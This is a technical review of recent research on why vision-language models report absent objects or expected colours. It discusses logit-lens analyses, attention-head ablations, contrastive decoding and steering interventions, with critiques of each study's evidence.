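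The two groups also overlap. A model may report a blurred round shape as a bowl partly because it is on a kitchen table. Hiding the shape would remove the bowl from the description, so the case would count as visual uncertainty even if the model would not have reported a bowl without the kitchen. The 2:1 ratio therefore doesn't mean that associations cause only a third of the inventions. The contextual cases also aren't all associations with the image, because the model might add a microwave simply because it has just written "a sink, an oven and a".

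*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* still gives attention a role, reporting that hallucinations are frequent when the image contributes little relative to the text. This could be true even if models attend to the image equally for real and invented objects, because the balance between image and text also depends on how strongly the text points to a particular word.

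Wang and colleagues used a different remedy for each group. For visual uncertainty, they kept the image with the patches hidden. For contextual cases, they combined the model's scores for the next word with the lens scores of the most-attended patch:

$$s(w) = (1 - \alpha)\, s_{\text{patch}}(w) + \alpha\, s_{\text{model}}(w)$$

In the kitchen, this gives extra weight to "vent". With both remedies, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions containing an invented object fell from 49.8 to 26.8 per cent. On AMBER, another set of annotated images, the descriptions covered about the same share of real objects as before (51.2 against 51.0 per cent). This result combines the two remedies, so it doesn't confirm that the two groups have different causes.

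### Poor visual features

Many false reports may begin with features too poor to distinguish one object from another. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Beyond Language Priors* for short answers, where there is little text to mislead the model. In LLaVA-1.5, the average cosine similarity between image and text embeddings was 0.158 when the model answered correctly and −0.122 when it hallucinated.

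They also estimated which parts of the image influenced each answer. When the model wrongly denied that an object was present, the influence was more spread out than in correct answers. When it wrongly reported an object, the influence was more concentrated, often on an irrelevant region.

Their strongest evidence comes from changing the visual input. LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy fell from 84.2 per cent to between 73.9 and 82.2 per cent when they added noise, reduced the resolution or used a weaker encoder. With a stronger SigLIP encoder, it rose to 86.4 per cent. Feature quality affects these errors, but accuracy also counts missed objects as errors, and encoders can differ in the associations they have learned.

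Xu and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of almost identical images, in which they had altered the pixels of one image just enough to change the model's answer. The precision and recall they report imply that LLaVA-1.5's false reports fell from about 35 to 22 per cent on the adversarial set, and from 14 to 11 per cent on the random set. We'd expect a larger improvement for objects that often appear alongside those in the image if associations decide the answer mainly when the visual evidence is weak.

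Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not follow this pattern. Its accuracy on the adversarial set rose from 86.4 to 87.7 per cent because it recognised more of the objects that were present, but its false reports roughly doubled, from about 5 to 10 per cent. Overall accuracy can therefore improve even when a model reports more absent objects.

Tiny changes to the pixels can reverse an answer, but this is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations. The researchers searched for those changes deliberately, and ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

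### Losing track of the image

In a long answer or chain of reasoning, the model may find the right visual evidence at first but stop using it later. The visual tokens remain in the sequence, but the middle layers have to keep retrieving information from them as the text gets longer. If they fail, the model relies more and more on its own earlier words. Some researchers try to prevent this by recording which visual tokens receive repeated attention early in the answer and increasing attention to them later.

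The captions that Jiang and colleagues collected from LLaVA-1.5-7B are consistent with such a failure:

| Maximum length of caption | Captions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that were invented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 tokens | 23.8% | 8.0% |
| 128 tokens | 52.4% | 15.5% |
| 256 tokens | 53.0% | 15.6% |

The extra opportunities for error in longer captions don't explain why the share of mentioned objects that were invented nearly doubled. If half of the objects in the 128-token captions came after the first 64 tokens, about 23 per cent of those later objects were invented.

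Association could cause the same increase. A caption usually begins with the most obvious objects, and once the model has named them, it may go on to name things that usually appear with them. To separate the explanations, researchers could put several hundred words of unrelated text between the image and a question about an absent object that fits the scene. They could then repeat the test with an absent object that doesn't fit, to see whether the extra text makes all false reports more common or mainly those that fit the scene.

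## What decides the answer when the image contradicts expectation?

If a model calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it and answered from expectation anyway. A better vision encoder should fix the first problem, but it might do little if the model already encodes the blue.

### Blue and yellow across the layers

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten VLMs on 493 photographs of objects in the wrong colour. They asked for the object's colour and applied the logit lens at the last position, where the model produces its answer. At each layer they compared the score for the colour in the picture with the score for the usual colour, taking the best of six written forms of each word (such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE"):

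$$\text{gap}^{l} = \max_{w \in \text{blue}} s^{l}(w) - \max_{w \in \text{yellow}} s^{l}(w)$$

The crossover is the layer where the gap first becomes positive and stays positive at the next layer. A crossover doesn't settle the answer, as some invented scores show:

| After layer | "blue" | "yellow" | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 16 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| 24 | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| 32 (output) | 14 | 16 | −2 |

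"Blue" is the more likely answer in the middle layers but not at the output. If only these two answers were possible, "blue" would have a probability of 88 per cent after layer 16 and 12 per cent at the end. A real late reversal of this kind occurred in LLaVA-1.5 with the black apple, where "red" became more likely than "black" in the last two layers.

The colour in the picture had the higher final score in 58 to 96 per cent of photographs, depending on the model. The average crossover came between 36 and 71 per cent of the way through the layers, but its depth did not reliably predict the outcome. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B crossed over at similar depths (60 and 66 per cent), yet the visible colour scored higher in 96 per cent of cases in LLaVA-OneVision and only 58 per cent in InternVL2-8B. This share was higher in larger versions of the weaker models, rising from 58 to 87 per cent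 between the 8B and 26B versions of InternVL2 and from 75 to 96 per cent between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2-VL.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes on the seven smaller models to test whether the models had encoded the blue when they answered "yellow". A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes already reached an AUC between 0.865 and 1.0, and their confidence was almost the same for successes and failures. The researchers also measured the distance between a model's hidden states for the recoloured photograph and for the original. In all ten models, the average distance was similar for successes and failures (ratios of 0.81 to 1.20).

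The gap in the final layer did predict success. Across the seven smaller models, it correlated at 0.847 with the share of photographs on which the visible colour won, compared with 0.198 for the distance between hidden states. However, the researchers counted a success when the final gap was positive, so a strong correlation is almost inevitable. The evidence that failures are encoded as well as successes is more interesting, but it also has weaknesses. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. Their probes may have detected that a photograph was unusual without identifying the colour.

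Some of the failures may also have been correct answers. InternVL2-8B favoured the visible colour in only 58 per cent of the 493 photographs, but its answers to questions about 293 of them were 83.6 per cent accurate. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the visible colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at the final layer. These models were evidently about to write another word, perhaps "The", so comparing the two colours at that position may not show which one they would eventually choose. If many of the failures were in fact correct answers, they will resemble the successes.

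The patching experiment also needs careful interpretation. The researchers copied hidden states from the run on a yellow banana into the run on the blue one, at about the depth of the crossover. When they copied every position, 60 to 84 per cent of answers in nine models changed from the visible colour to the usual one. Such a change is almost guaranteed, because once every hidden state after a layer matches the run on the yellow banana, the later layers perform the same computation and should produce the same next word. Yellow is also the visible colour in the picture that supplied those states, so the result is little evidence of how a model weighs a picture against expectation.

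Patching only the image positions changed 51 to 84 per cent of answers, while patching only the text positions changed at most 2 per cent and patching only the last position at most 1 per cent. At this depth, the models therefore still depend on colour information at the image positions. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that patching the last position fails in VLMs, but this can be true only for the layers they tested, because after the final layer that position alone determines the next word.

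### Attention heads for the usual colour

Models also make the opposite mistake, reporting the colour in the picture when asked for the usual one. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked five models what colour a recoloured strawberry was in the picture and what colour a strawberry usually is. On the question about the usual colour, accuracy was 92 to 96 per cent with an ordinary photograph but 18 to 56 per cent with the recoloured one.

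For each model, the researchers kept only the objects for which it answered both questions about the recoloured photograph correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of 467. They then swapped the outputs of single attention heads between the two runs, at the last position, and looked for heads that shifted the answer. Between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of heads stood out, most of them in the second half of the network. Some of these heads promoted the change and others opposed it. The table shows what happened when the researchers set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero.

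| Model | Heads removed | Usual-colour answers that changed | Visible-colour answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. In PaliGemma 2 3B, removing a single head changed 59 per cent of the usual-colour answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no single head changed more than 9.4 per cent, so many heads contribute. A few late heads directly raise the score of the answer word. Most of the others seem instead to control which information reaches the last position. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, for example, they attend less to the image when the question is about the usual colour.

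The two runs differed only in the question, so these heads may respond to the word "usually" while other components retrieve "red". To check, Lietzow and colleagues searched for heads again, this time changing the picture and keeping the question the same. The second search found many of the same heads, but removing the new set from Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed 40.6 per cent of the visible-colour answers and only 1.4 per cent of the usual-colour answers. Answers from the picture can evidently depend on particular heads too, and some of the asymmetry in the table comes from how the researchers chose the heads.

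The heads are not specific to colour. The researchers repeated the search on strange scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same heads, using 17 to 33 usable images per model. Removing the heads found on these scenes changed 38 to 59 per cent of answers about what is usual and 4 to 14 per cent of answers about what the picture showed.

We still don't know whether these heads make a model call a blue banana yellow, because the analysis left out every object whose visible colour the model got wrong. Removing the heads when the model makes such errors would test this directly. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) identifies heads involved in the same kind of conflict and shows that suppressing their attention to the image leaves POPE accuracy unchanged in two models. These heads may therefore play little part in ordinary recognition, although other heads could have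 compensated for the suppression.

### A false number in the prompt

A misleading expectation can also come from the user. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed three models photographs of objects the models could count correctly, then asked for descriptions with prompts that overstated the number, such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies" for a picture of three.

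When the prompt overstated the number of objects in a picture of two to four, the models described the false number in about 20 to 40 per cent of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, the rate approached 80 to 90 per cent, and one response described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were less confident of the larger counts before they saw the misleading prompt, which suggests that they rely on the prompt more when the visual evidence is weak. But the correlation between confidence and resistance to the false number was modest, at 0.37 to 0.46 in two models and 0.1 in the third.

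The researchers replaced the outputs of single attention heads with their averages, ranked the heads by how often this restored the true count, and then removed the best few together:

| Model | Heads removed | Repeats the false number | Gives the true number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

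Removing random heads from the same layers lowered the rate of false numbers by only 2 to 6 percentage points. Removing the selected heads also reduced colour errors in all three models when the prompt mentioned a purple banana but the picture showed a yellow one. In LLaVA-OneVision, the error rate fell from 99 to 5 per cent.

Rudman and colleagues found many of these heads in the language model's first layer, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL. The two models share a language model, and five of their top ten heads are the same. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found are in much later layers, but the tasks differ. A false number is already in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it, whereas the usual colour of a strawberry has to come from the model's weights. Lietzow and colleagues also edited only the last position, so they could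 have missed heads that act earlier in the sequence. Even so, an intervention that stops a model from repeating a user's mistake may not stop it from calling a blue banana yellow.

### Two pathways for objects that are absent

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that cause false answers to POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about objects that usually accompany the ones present. They added enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce five models to guessing. They then restored the clean output of one attention or feed-forward component at a time and measured how far the scores moved towards the right answer.

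The paper calls one group of components the grounding pathway. These components moved the scores further in cases where the model normally answered correctly, and they are mostly in the middle and late layers. The hallucination pathway consists of components that moved the scores further in cases where the model normally hallucinated. It is concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network.

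The names "grounding components" and "hallucination components" can mislead. When a model hallucinated, restoring grounding components pushed it towards the false answer in all five models, while restoring hallucination components pushed four of them slightly towards the right one. Liu and colleagues infer that the grounding components come to encode the false answer. But they grouped the questions by the model's own answers, so any component that carries the model's answer will push the model towards that answer, right or wrong, wherever the error began.

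Suppressing the components gives better evidence that they matter. The researchers multiplied the outputs of the hallucination pathway by 0.25 or 0.5, restricting this to the ten strongest components in LLaVA. False reports fell by 40 to 76 per cent, while overall accuracy fell by at most 2 points. The last column of the table follows from the published accuracies if half the questions are about objects that are present, as is usual in POPE.

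| Model | Absent objects reported | Present objects recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 85% → 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82% → 80% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88% → 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92% → 78% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 92% → 85% |

Llama-3.2's rate of false reports fell by 14 points, but the share of present objects it missed rose by 14 points. Suppression therefore seems mainly to make the models say "no" more often, though not equally for all types of question. On another benchmark, where every correct answer was "no", Qwen3-VL's errors about relations between objects fell by 36 per cent, but its errors about attributes hardly changed. Only two of the five models improved much on attributes, so this pathway may have little to do with cases like the blue banana.

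### A lamp that is not there

A model's strong tendency to say "yes" can hide visual information that it has. In a blog post, one researcher describes asking LLaVA-1.5-7B whether a particular object, such as a lamp, was present in each of 39 photographs. The model answered "yes" every time, whether or not the object was there.

The researcher then used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a hidden state makes more likely, on the visual tokens. Among the 32,000 words in the vocabulary, the name of an object in the picture had a median rank of 16. The name of an absent object ranked 111th if it was mentioned in the question and 430th if it wasn't. When the question was "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", the model chose correctly in 77 of 78 trials, counting "Dalmatian" as a dog.

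So the internal state separates present objects from absent ones even when the yes-or-no answer doesn't. But the lens found only a weaker signal for "lamp", which falls short of representing that the lamp is absent. Choosing between a lamp and a dog only requires comparing two signals, while a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold for how strong the "lamp" signal must be. A badly placed threshold would produce wrong answers even with good visual information.

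The experiment covers one model and 13 kinds of object, and its prompts put the question before the image, which is unusual. That order lets the word "lamp" influence the visual tokens, which may explain the rise from rank 430 to 111. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 falsely reports far fewer than 100 per cent of absent objects, so the order might also have encouraged the "yes" answers.

One of the researcher's edits did produce an association. Exchanging the "car" and "plane" directions in the visual tokens of a photograph of a parked car made the model describe a plane in the sky, though the photograph showed no sky. The edited tokens may have evoked the sky, or the language model may have continued a familiar phrase.

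### The same question without the image

Removing the image gives a more direct estimate of the language prior. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B questions from POPE's random set with and without the image and compared its next-word probabilities. The KL divergence between the two averaged 1.20 when the model's answer was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. So when the model was wrong, its probabilities were, on average, closer to those it produced without the image.

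This is fairly good evidence that the language prior contributes to errors, but it can't show that the prior was unusually strong. When an object is blurred or tiny, the model gets little visual information about it, so its answer will stay close to its text-only answer even if the prior is weak.

Ren and colleagues argue that the vision encoder is not the source of LLaVA's errors, because CLIP correctly judged whether the object was present in 83 per cent of the cases that LLaVA got wrong. But the accuracy, precision and recall they report together imply that about four fifths of these cases were objects that LLaVA had missed. When LLaVA had reported an absent object, CLIP was also wrong about 85 per cent of the time. At least in this test, the false reports could well have begun in the encoder.

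Their correction method, NoLan, subtracts the text-only scores from the ordinary ones:

$$s_{\text{new}}(w) = s_{\text{image}}(w) + \alpha\,\big(s_{\text{image}}(w) - s_{\text{text}}(w)\big)$$

In the invented banana example, the final scores are 14 for "blue" and 16 for "yellow". If the scores without the picture are 10 and 17, the picture raised "blue" by 4 points and lowered "yellow" by 1. With α = 1, the method doubles both effects, so "blue" rises to 18, "yellow" falls to 15, and the answer changes to "blue".

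With the version of NoLan that increases α when the two sets of probabilities are similar, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the MSCOCO questions rose from 83.3 to 87.1 per cent on POPE's random set and from 79.0 to 83.8 per cent on the adversarial set. The gain was slightly larger on the adversarial set, which asks about objects that usually appear together, as we'd expect if NoLan weakens such associations. But Qwen-VL gained more on the random set. Part of the improvement may also come from less random answers, because the baseline sampled its answers from the model's probabilities and NoLan can make those probabilities more extreme.

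A model can keep the answer it would give from text alone even when the picture shows that the answer is wrong. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to complete sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the picture, the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball, but a model may still answer "volleyball", as it would without the picture. In the cases where four models kept a wrong text-only answer, they still recognised the right activity 64 to 93 per cent of the time when asked about it directly, but they correctly rejected questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?" only 16 to 30 per cent of the time. A tendency to say "yes" could explain both results, and so could a failure to match each activity to the right group.

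The expectation can also come from the model's visual representations, not only from the language model. A probe can recover yellow from the encoder's states for a grey banana, and *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes visual tokens that decode as support for the expected answer even when the picture contradicts it. Masking those tokens weakened the influence of expectation. Worked examples in the prompt also helped, and shifted attention towards the tokens that supported the correct answer.

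### Finding a direction and correcting an answer

In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in four models how far they could counter a misleading expectation by finding the direction in which it moves the hidden state and moving the state back. For each question, the models received a screenshot and had to identify which of four regions contained a target, such as a button. The prompt also falsely stated that the target had been in a particular region on an earlier screen. In most of the resulting errors, the model picked that region.

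For each example, they subtracted the hidden state with irrelevant text in the prompt from the state with the misleading text. From 400 such differences per model, they computed the directions along which the differences varied most, and measured how much of a new difference Δ these directions could describe:

$$\text{share captured} = \frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2} \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h - 0.25\,P\Delta$$

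The matrix *P* keeps the part of Δ that lies along the chosen directions, and the second formula is the correction, which they applied at the last position in the late layers. With 16 directions, the share captured was 37 to 55 per cent. When they shuffled the pairs, so that the two states came from different examples, it fell to 27 to 45 per cent. Correctly matched pairs therefore gave a better description of the internal change, but they hardly improved the corrections:

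| Edit to the hidden state | Errors corrected, out of 66 |
| --- | --- |
| Directions from matched pairs | 60 |
| Directions from shuffled pairs | 59 |
| Shuffled edit, only the part along the matched directions | 59 |
| Shuffled edit, only the remaining part | 20 |
| Random directions | 7 |

All the partial and random edits were the same size as the matched one, so the poor result for random directions shows that the choice of direction matters. The shuffled pairs did almost as well as the matched ones because 66 to 85 per cent of their edit, measured by squared length, lay along the matched directions. A direction can therefore change the answer without being the best description of what went wrong.

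The high success rate doesn't make this a practical remedy, because computing Δ requires a second run on the same question without the misleading text, and someone who knew which text was misleading could just delete it.

A fixed direction that works on any input is harder to find. Liu and colleagues trained probes on attention heads to distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones, and the probe on the best head in each model was 83 to 90 per cent accurate. Steering along the probes' directions lowered false reports by an average of 4.1 percentage points, while scaling the components of the hallucination pathway lowered them by 7.4. The strongest single direction captured only 45 to 69 per cent of the variation associated with hallucination in those components, which may be why steering along one direction was less effective.

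Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's hidden states for recoloured and ordinary photographs, then added it to the hidden states for recoloured objects. They also tried a version based on sparse autoencoder features. At the best layer, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points in three models. The largest gain, in InternVL2, came from an edit at layer 3, while edits near the crossover, where "blue" overtakes "yellow", did almost nothing. The crossover may therefore be too late to change the model's answer. Adding a vector for unusual colours could also create new errors on ordinary photographs, such as those of yellow bananas, so the edit needs testing on them too.
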